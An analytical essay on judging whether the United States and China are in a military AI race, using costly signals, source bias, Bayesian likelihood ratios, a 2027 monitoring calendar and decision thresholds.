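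Sometimes a project disappears from public view because it has become more important. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that American stealth research began openly and was classified later. A Soviet analyst who took the silence for a loss of interest would have been badly wrong. If an open AI project disappears, analysts should check what its staff and suppliers do next.

### Showing a capability or hiding it

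A rival has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it, but that knowledge can also help the rival copy the weapon or find a counter. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival might struggle to counter it.

| Capability | What a rival could do after learning of it | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
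| Cyber tool that exploits an unknown software flaw | Fix the flaw within days | Hide it |
| Hundreds of thousands of cheap drones | Build defences over several years | Show it |
| New method of training AI models | Try the same approach | Hide it |
| Autonomous weapon that doesn't work | Waste money on defences against it | Show it |

Even showing the results of a new training method can give a lot away. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked. The release showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may well have started before it saw o1, but a military laboratory with a similar advance would still have good reason to keep it secret.

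The weapon that doesn't work is an example of what Mahnken calls a "dead end", a display meant to send a rival down an unproductive path. Mahnken also suggests that the United States could hint at capabilities it doesn't have, and names autonomy as one area where revealing progress might provoke rivals into costly reactions. A Chinese analyst watching an American drone demonstration therefore has to consider that it might be partly for show.

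A demonstration of a capability during a crisis or after a defeat may be weaker evidence of technical progress than the same demonstration in a quiet year. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen et al. (2024) used a mathematical model of a crisis to study when a state might reveal a secret capability. A state might do so as a substitute for direct military pressure, to restrain a risk-taking rival, or to make up for setbacks in another war. The inference about timing rests on this model, however, and Jensen et al. warn that the historical record is uneven because most states conceal or exaggerate their power.

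Most procurement documents probably aren't deliberate signals. Mahnken acknowledges that classification rules and bureaucratic habit often determine what a state reveals. A fake PLA tender would also waste the time of the companies the PLA is trying to attract. The more likely problem is that public tenders overrepresent the projects the PLA doesn't mind foreigners seeing.

### Why costly acts are harder to fake

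The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can *sink costs* by spending money it cannot get back, or it can *tie its hands* by making a commitment that would be expensive or embarrassing to break. Both are more convincing than a statement because a bluffing government has less reason to do either.

Suppose one government wants a force of AI-guided drones and values it at $3 billion. Another has no use for the drones but would gain $300 million if its rival believed it was building them. Either government would give a speech or stage a $50 million demonstration, but only the first would place a $1 billion order. A rival can therefore infer from the order, but not from the speech or the demonstration, that the government wants the drones.

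A bluff costs a government only the money it cannot recover. If it buys $1 billion of AI chips and could resell them for $800 million, the purchase costs $200 million, which a bluffing government could afford. The possible gain also matters. If a rival would waste $5 billion on defences against drones that do not exist, and the bluffing government valued that waste at more than $1 billion, even an order that cost it the full $1 billion could be a bluff. Analysts can look for spending after the display, such as on instructors and spare parts, which a bluffing government would rather avoid.

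In 2023, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It recommended pledges that a government could not break without political, reputational or financial damage, but warned that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. Hegseth's promise of an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 constrains him a little, because missing a public deadline would be embarrassing. A later defence secretary could drop the plan with much less embarrassment.

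Statements still deserve some weight, especially when leaders repeat them for years. *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) points out that many analysts dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in chips during the 2010s. China then adopted sweeping industrial policies and made much more progress than those analysts had expected. Bick and Potter think leaders' statements are a better guide to their long-term aims than to their immediate plans. Vladimir Putin, for example, described his aims in Ukraine for years, but just days before he invaded, he told the German chancellor that he would pull back troops.

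By this reasoning, China's long-term plans are some evidence against a government push for AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. But a government hiding such a push would leave it out of its plans too. The article also reports that China has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. This is better evidence, though not conclusive, given how much of China's computing power outsiders cannot trace.

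### Sources with something to gain

In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

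*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers and industry leaders, especially in the United States but also in China, use the idea of a race to resist domestic rules and weaken international ones. Military services benefit from the idea when they request funding, and companies that sell procurement data, such as Datenna, benefit when customers are worried about Chinese suppliers. Commercial interests differ, though. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology.

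Suppose, for example, that a drone company would warn Congress about Chinese drones 90 percent of the time if China were ahead and 80 percent of the time if it were not. A warning should hardly change anyone's mind, because it is only slightly more likely if China is ahead. Silence would be stronger evidence, because the company would stay silent 20 percent of the time if China were not ahead and 10 percent of the time if it were. An open admission that Chinese drones were worse would probably be stronger still.

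This discount applies to the company's opinion. If the company also provides contracts or photographs that others can check, its motives matter much less. Wang's claim would be more credible with a list of the spending it covered, because a 2021 study by Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the two armed forces were spending about the same on AI.

People who argue against the idea of a race also have interests and can make similar mistakes. Arbel and Tokson want to preserve ordinary regulation of AI. Transformer writes that Palantir won "up to $10b" in contracts while warning about China. This is probably the ceiling of the 2025 Army agreement, so it exaggerates what Palantir gained. The article also says the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scharre's figure for 2020 was $5 billion. Depending on the starting figure, spending more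 than doubled or fell by 64 percent, so people on either side could pick the figure that supports their argument.

A source's funding is a limited guide to its position on the race. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded CSET, whose work on Chinese tenders has encouraged faster American military buying. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which says that Silicon Valley has overstated the race. An analyst who dismissed everything the foundation paid for would lose good evidence on both sides.

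It is more useful to check whether several sources depend on the same person. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's strategy has other priorities. Rendall and colleagues quote him in support of a similar view, as does *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same researchers. The Transformer article draws on a paper he co-wrote. These works also cite other evidence, but an analyst who counted them as four independent findings would give his research too much weight. The same applies to several news reports based on one CSET study.

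### When a finding helps to cause a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking as if there were one. They worried that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, because companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

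Later versions of the argument describe how talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson argue that each government's investment looks threatening to the other, which responds by investing more, and that each round provides new evidence of a race. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing probably makes sense for a country only if its opponent is racing too. If so, a false report that China is racing could be especially harmful, because it could persuade the United States to start racing, which could give China a reason to follow.

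Richardson's equations give a sense of how large the effect could be. In the earlier example with weak reactions, both countries' spending settled at $10 billion. Suppose the first country's analysts now always overestimate the rival's spending by half, while the rival's analysts get the first country's spending right. Spending settles when:

0.4x = 0.2 × 1.5y + 2

0.4y = 0.2x + 2

The solution is x = 14 and y = 12, so the analysts' mistake adds $4 billion to their own country's spending and $2 billion to the rival's. The analysts would see the rival's spending rise and might think they had been right. If both countries overestimated each other's spending by half, each would settle at $20 billion. If both saw twice the real figure, spending would never settle.

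Research on procurement can enter this loop. If the Pentagon speeds up its purchasing, as Probasco and colleagues recommend, Chinese analysts will notice and may recommend that the PLA do the same. An analyst can check for this by searching budget documents and testimony for references to published studies of the rival. If officials cite a study when they ask for more money, that is good evidence that they are reacting to their idea of the rival. The rival's later response would not show that the study was right.

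There is less evidence that race talk has already changed Chinese behaviour. Transformer reports that a participant at a Shanghai meeting said America's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's account and concerns safety rules, not weapons purchases. Governments also have their own intelligence services, so a published study may add little to what they already believe.

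The main reply is that failing to warn also does harm. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) say that the early Soviet atomic bomb was one of several influences that pushed the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. Sputnik, another surprise, led to the creation of the agency now called DARPA. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that President Trump had been right to cancel the previous administration's AI order. Keeping quiet about a rival's progress can therefore fuel a race too, if the progress later comes as a shock. And if racing makes sense only when the opponent is racing, failing to notice a real race could be as harmful as imagining one.

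The reply is a convincing argument against suppressing evidence, but it doesn't justify calling every increase a race. An analyst can report that the PLA has requested software for finding submarines without claiming to know whether Beijing is racing towards superintelligence. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception and in countering Chinese sensors, but also talk to China about the responsible use of AI in military decisions. Better decoys for submarines would be useful whether or not the two countries are in an AI race.

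## Combining the indicators into a judgement

Most indicators of a military AI race are weak on their own. Together they can still make a convincing case if they come from separate sources and each is more likely in a race than under the other explanations. An analyst who combines them by general impression will probably overcount, because many budget lines, contracts and new accounts look like a lot of evidence even if a single order from the defence secretary produced most of them.

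A more careful procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the rival explanations and how likely each seems at the start.
2. Decide what to measure, and what result would count as a sign of a race, before looking at the figures.
3. Estimate how likely each finding would be under each explanation.
4. Look for findings that share a source or a cause, and avoid counting them twice.
5. Write down which new finding would change the answer, and by how much.

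### Scoring one item at a time

The third step produces a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes a CIA research project in which analysts estimated this ratio for each new item and a computer did the rest:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

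Suppose foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is imminent than if it isn't. The ratio is 2, so even odds of war become 2 to 1. Zlotnick cites research suggesting that people are better at judging single items of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from all of them together.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Country A has just fielded software that recognizes vehicles in drone video, and an analyst wants to know whether country B is racing against country A. The analyst starts with even odds.

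| Finding about country B | Chance in a race | Chance otherwise | Ratio | Probability of a race so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It orders decoys that fool image-recognition software | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| A newspaper reports that it has brought its AI funding forward by a year | 40% | 20% | 2 | 86% |
| Its AI tenders rise by 20 percent | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 88% |

The final odds are 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2 to 1, and 7.2 / 8.2 is about 88 percent. If the newspaper's only source was the decoy order, its report adds no new evidence, so its ratio is 1 and the odds fall to 3.6 to 1, or about 78 percent. If the newspaper had also spoken to one budget official, the analyst might give the report a ratio of 1.4, which would make the probability about 83 percent.

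A general rise in AI spending hardly changes the odds of a reactive race. Suppose the chance of a rise is 95 percent in a reactive race, 85 percent in parallel modernization, 95 percent in a commercial boom and 90 percent in a one-sided build-up. If the last three are equally likely, the average chance of a rise without a race is 90 percent. The likelihood ratio is 95 / 90, or about 1.06, which raises a 50 percent probability of a race to only 51 percent. Ten more articles about the same rise would not raise it any further.

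### Choosing the threshold first

The American defence budget for 2027 shows why the second step comes before the third. The Pentagon's request passed Wallace's 10 percent threshold with the reconciliation money and fell just short without it. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) compares the ordinary request with the 2026 base budget, leaving out that year's reconciliation money, and puts the rise at $242 billion, or 28 percent.

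Congress may also grant less than the Pentagon asked for. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported on 23 November that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, expected a total closer to $1 trillion. That would be about 1 percent below the 2026 total.

An analyst who chose the baseline afterwards could therefore get either answer. A sensible rule, fixed in advance, would be to compare the money Congress has actually granted, from all sources, in both years. The same rule should apply to AI lines within the budget.

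### Shared causes, old evidence and doubtful reports

Two findings can overlap even when they come from different documents. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. By the time the troops move, the analyst has ruled out a calm outcome. The remaining possibilities are an invasion or extreme pressure short of one, and troop movements are almost equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, although the same movements would have been alarming a month earlier.

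Hegseth's orders to adopt AI have a similar effect on American contracts. Suppose a command has a 60 percent chance of buying an AI planning tool if there is a race. Without a race, the chance might be 20 percent if commands choose for themselves but 55 percent if the secretary has told them all to buy AI. Once the analyst knows about the order, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.1.

Doubts about accuracy can also shrink a ratio quickly. Suppose the PLA would publish a tender naming an American AI program in 20 percent of races and 2 percent of other cases, for a ratio of 10. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a bad translation makes it look as if such a tender exists when none does, the chances of seeing an apparent tender rise to 24 percent and 6.9 percent, and the ratio drops to 3.5. Zlotnick warns that analysts tend to judge a report's accuracy by whether they already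 believe its conclusion. In 1962, an analyst who thought Moscow would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba had a reason to dismiss refugees who said they had seen them.

Evidence about government policy also gets weaker with age, because governments change their minds. CSET's published counts of Chinese tenders and awards end in December 2024. They are still decent evidence of what the PLA wanted then, but they should carry less weight in a judgement about December 2026.

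Signals in a race are also harder to interpret because each side's actions partly cause the other's. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba, hoping to make their deployment less likely. A careless analyst might have treated the warnings as a sign that missiles were coming. Hegseth's announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command may likewise change what the PLA does next, but it is not evidence of what the PLA was already doing. Zlotnick suggests judging the effect of such events directly, by asking what the odds are now if they were even before the announcement.

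Writing everything down in this way does not guarantee a better answer. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) tested a related technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts check each item of evidence against several explanations. Among 227 people given six cases to judge, those who used the technique were no more coherent than those who used none, and they also gave weight to evidence that did not really distinguish between the explanations. Estimating ratios addresses this mistake more directly, but the ratios are still somebody's opinion, and their main benefit is that a critic can see which one to dispute.

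### Looking for direct evidence of reaction

The most useful document would be a budget justification or tender that named the rival's AI program as the reason for a purchase. None of the examples Probasco and colleagues published from their collection of PLA tenders names Maven or another American AI program. This is mild evidence against a reaction, since PLA buyers sometimes name foreign technology, such as the Japanese encryption method. But a buyer can copy an American system without mentioning it, and the most revealing requests may be secret.

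One tender comes fairly close. The PLA asked for a system to detect deepfakes, including four detection models and three sets of test data. Such a system is useful only if somebody is making deepfakes, who could be the United States, Taiwanese activists or ordinary fraudsters. The PLA might also want to check the quality of its own forgeries. It separately requested AI to digest foreign laboratory research and think-tank reports, so at least some PLA units want to know what rivals are working on.

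The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that some of the PLA's approaches mirror American programs such as Replicator and CJADC2, the plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders. But any army with drones and several incompatible networks would want something similar.

Probasco and colleagues also give a reason for Chinese purchases that has little to do with American AI. The PLA sees software that helps commanders make decisions as a way to compensate for its officers' weaknesses, which would exist whatever the Pentagon bought.

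American documents mention China often but vaguely. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies its 2027 defence bill by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and complains that the forces have been slow to learn from modern battlefields. In budget testimony for the Department of War, Hegseth said that America's "unipolar moment" was over. These statements make it likely that Washington is arming partly because of China, but they don't show that it is buying AI because of Chinese AI.

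### The evidence in late 2026

The ratios in this table compare a reactive race in military AI with the other three explanations combined. A race here means that each military is adopting AI faster because of what the other is doing with it. The numbers are rough judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Indicator | What is seen | Explanation it favours | Ratio | Main weakness |
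|---|---|---|---|---|
| US budget | A huge drone request, mostly unfunded | One-sided build-up or race | 1.1 | Most of the money is not for AI |
| US contracts | Fast growth in obligations | Commercial boom | 1.0 | Searches miss many older contracts |
| US fielding | Maven and GenAI.mil spread within months | Commercial boom, helped by orders from above | 1.2 | Having an account is not the same as using it well |
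| US strategy and commands | Hegseth calls adoption a race and promises a new command | Race or one-sided build-up | 1.5 | The stated rival is China's military, not its AI |
| Chinese tenders | Many requests for finding submarines, some for DeepSeek | Reaction to American naval power, and a commercial boom | 1.2 | The published requests end in 2024, apart from a few later ones |
| Chinese awards | Modest growth from 2023 to 2024 | Parallel modernization | 0.9 | One growth rate, with secret work missing |
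| Chinese military writing | Strategists follow American plans closely | Race or commercial boom | 1.3 | Essays cost little |
| Exercises | Simulated dogfights, armed robot dogs, Scarlet Dragon | Parallel modernization | 1.0 | Both sides choose what to show |
| Chips and export controls | China replaces American chips, both governments restrict exports | Reaction, but mostly in industry | 1.2 | Few chips traceable to the armed forces |
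| Documents naming a rival's AI program | None among CSET's published examples, only general references to China in American ones | Anything but a race | 0.7 | Secret documents may differ |

Multiplying all ten ratios gives 2.3, which would turn even odds into a probability of 70 percent. But the first four rows overlap heavily, because Hegseth's orders drive much of the budget, buying and fielding. Counting those four rows as a single ratio of 1.5 lowers the product to about 1.8.

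### Verdict on military adoption

Starting from even odds, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 gives a 64 percent chance of a reactive race in military AI. Even odds are probably too high, since statistical studies have rarely found clear reactions between rivals and armed forces often follow their own plans. Starting odds of 1 to 3 give a 37 percent chance. The public evidence therefore leaves the question largely unsettled, and the answer depends heavily on the analyst's starting odds.

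Other conclusions are much firmer. American forces are almost certainly adopting AI quickly, and the PLA is almost certainly experimenting with it widely. It is unclear whether the PLA has sped up since 2024. The United States is also quite likely reacting to China's overall military growth, and China to American submarines, with neither reacting much to the other's AI.

A single good document could change this. If an authentic PLA budget paper justified a targeting system by citing Maven, its ratio might be about 4. Replacing the 0.7 in the last row with 4 would raise the probability to 91 percent if the analyst started at even odds, or 77 percent from the more sceptical start. The analyst would still want a similar document from the American side to show a race in both directions.

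### Verdict on a state push for the most advanced AI

A *state push* means that a government is funding or directing a concentrated effort to build the most advanced AI, rather than just letting companies compete. Judging whether one is under way requires separate ratios, because most military purchases have little bearing on it.

For China, the strongest evidence is against a capability race. Companies build the country's strongest models, and no one has reported a concerted move to pool their computing power (likelihood ratio 0.5). Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips (0.6). Chinese companies still publish strong models for anyone to download (0.8). The travel limits on some DeepSeek staff are weak evidence for a race (1.2). Multiplied together, these ratios give 0.29, which lowers a starting probability of 25 percent to about 9 percent.

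However, the first two items may have the same cause. If Beijing's aim is to build up its own chipmakers, it may both refuse foreign chips and wait until it has enough Chinese ones to pool. Counting only the first item gives a probability of 14 percent. An analyst who began with even odds would end at 22 or 32 percent, depending on whether the second item is also counted. A secret project could also use a company's data centre, so the probability should not be close to zero.

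The American case is less clear. The Pentagon asked for $46 billion of AI infrastructure, including a centre for training models, which is perhaps twice as likely if the government wants its own push (2). It sought all of this money through reconciliation and none through the base budget, but this is only weak evidence of a low priority (0.7) because the choice of bill had a political motive. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* quotes White House budget documents saying that the aim was to separate Republican priorities from "Democrat waste" and to avoid matching increases for other departments. Permission to sell H200s to China also counts somewhat against a push (0.7). These three ratios multiply to almost exactly 1, so the analyst's estimate stays at about 25 percent.

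The money for the centre will probably not arrive soon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* had predicted that a Democratic majority in either chamber of Congress would block the reconciliation request, and Forecast International reported on 6 November that Democrats had won both. The old Congress sits until January, but Coons says it is out of time. If the administration still wants the centre, it will have to request the money in the ordinary budget, where the centre would compete with ships and aircraft.

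A race between the two governments for the most advanced AI requires a push by both, so it cannot be more likely than the less likely of the two pushes. A probability of around 10 percent seems reasonable for December 2026.

### A calendar for 2027

The analyst should update these estimates on a schedule, because updating only after alarming news gives that news too much weight. The thresholds below are suggestions, and the analyst should set the final ones before the figures come out.

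| When | What to check | Raises the odds of a race | Lowers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 11 December 2026 | Final 2027 defence appropriation | At least $4 billion for the DAWG, with cuts to other weapons | $1 billion or less, with no attempt to find more |
| March | China's defence budget | Growth 3 points above its recent average | Growth at or below the average |
| Early 2027 to spring | US budget request for 2028 | Base money for AI and autonomy doubles after removing transfers | The Pentagon drops the projects that lost their funding |
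| June to August | Congressional markups | A committee adds money and cites a specific Chinese AI program | Committees add money for jobs or suppliers at home |
| Every quarter | Samples of US contracts and Chinese tenders | AI's share of military purchases rises by half in both countries, but not among civilian buyers | Civilian purchases rise just as fast |
| Every quarter | Chip and data-centre figures | A government takes over a large share of the computing power | Companies keep it and sell access |
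| 1 October 2027 | Autonomous Warfare Command | It has its own trained units and rules for using AI | It misses the date, or only buys drones |

The American dates can slip. In 2026 the Pentagon detailed its request on 21 April (Defense Daily, *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27*, 2026), and House appropriators released their bill on 10 June (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). The new command may also appear under another name, because the Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command". The March announcement from Beijing is the weakest item on the list for AI, because even a large rise could pay for ships or salaries.

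Quarterly samples need to be large. Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 random Chinese notices and finds that 30 concern AI. Chance could easily produce anything from 20 to 40 in the next sample. To tell a 20 percent rise from chance, the analyst would need about 7,000 notices each quarter. A language model can sort that many cheaply, but the quarterly counts are comparable only if the method stays the same.

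Chip data need a similar check for rented computing. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request in which a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If more units rent computing this way, the PLA could buy fewer chips while using more of them.

### What a false alarm would look like

In spring 2027, the Pentagon requests triple the spending on Maven for 2028 and a first budget of several billion dollars for the Autonomous Warfare Command. A new study finds that Chinese AI tenders have risen by 40 percent. Newspapers report a surge on both sides, and officials in each country quote the reports when they ask for more money.

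A year later, most of the surge turns out to have other explanations. Much of the American increase was existing spending moved to new budget lines, and many of the extra Chinese tenders were for ordinary software with a new label. Civilian agencies and neutral countries had increased their AI purchases just as quickly. By then, though, one or both governments might have cut testing to keep up with a build-up that was partly imaginary, and a real build-up could appear in the next study.

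### What a missed race would look like

Analysts could make the opposite mistake in the same spring if Congress gives the Pentagon little money for AI, the number of new contracts levels off, and the PLA's tenders for cyber tools disappear from its website. They would conclude that both countries have lost interest.

Existing licences let American units switch to each new model within days of its release. PLA cyber units do the same with free Chinese models on servers they already own. Each side learns through its intelligence services how quickly the other is moving, and drops some approval steps to keep up. Because neither has to publish a new purchase, outsiders might first learn of the race from a major cyberattack, or from an accident with a system that nobody had tested properly.

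To detect this kind of race, the analyst should track the time between a model's release and its first military use, and any waivers of testing rules. Orders to speed up approval would be especially strong evidence if they cited the rival.

How much evidence to demand depends on what each mistake would cost. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the cost of failing to act in a real race, acting makes sense when the probability of a race is above:

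F / (F + M)

If missing a race would be four times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. The estimates of 37 to 64 percent for a military race are well above that, so they justify cheap precautions such as archiving Chinese tenders every day and protecting networks better. But if a government skips safety tests to field AI sooner, a false alarm could cause accidents and push the rival to skip tests too. If that would be as harmful as missing a race, the threshold is 50 percent, and the evidence in December 2026 does not clearly reach it.
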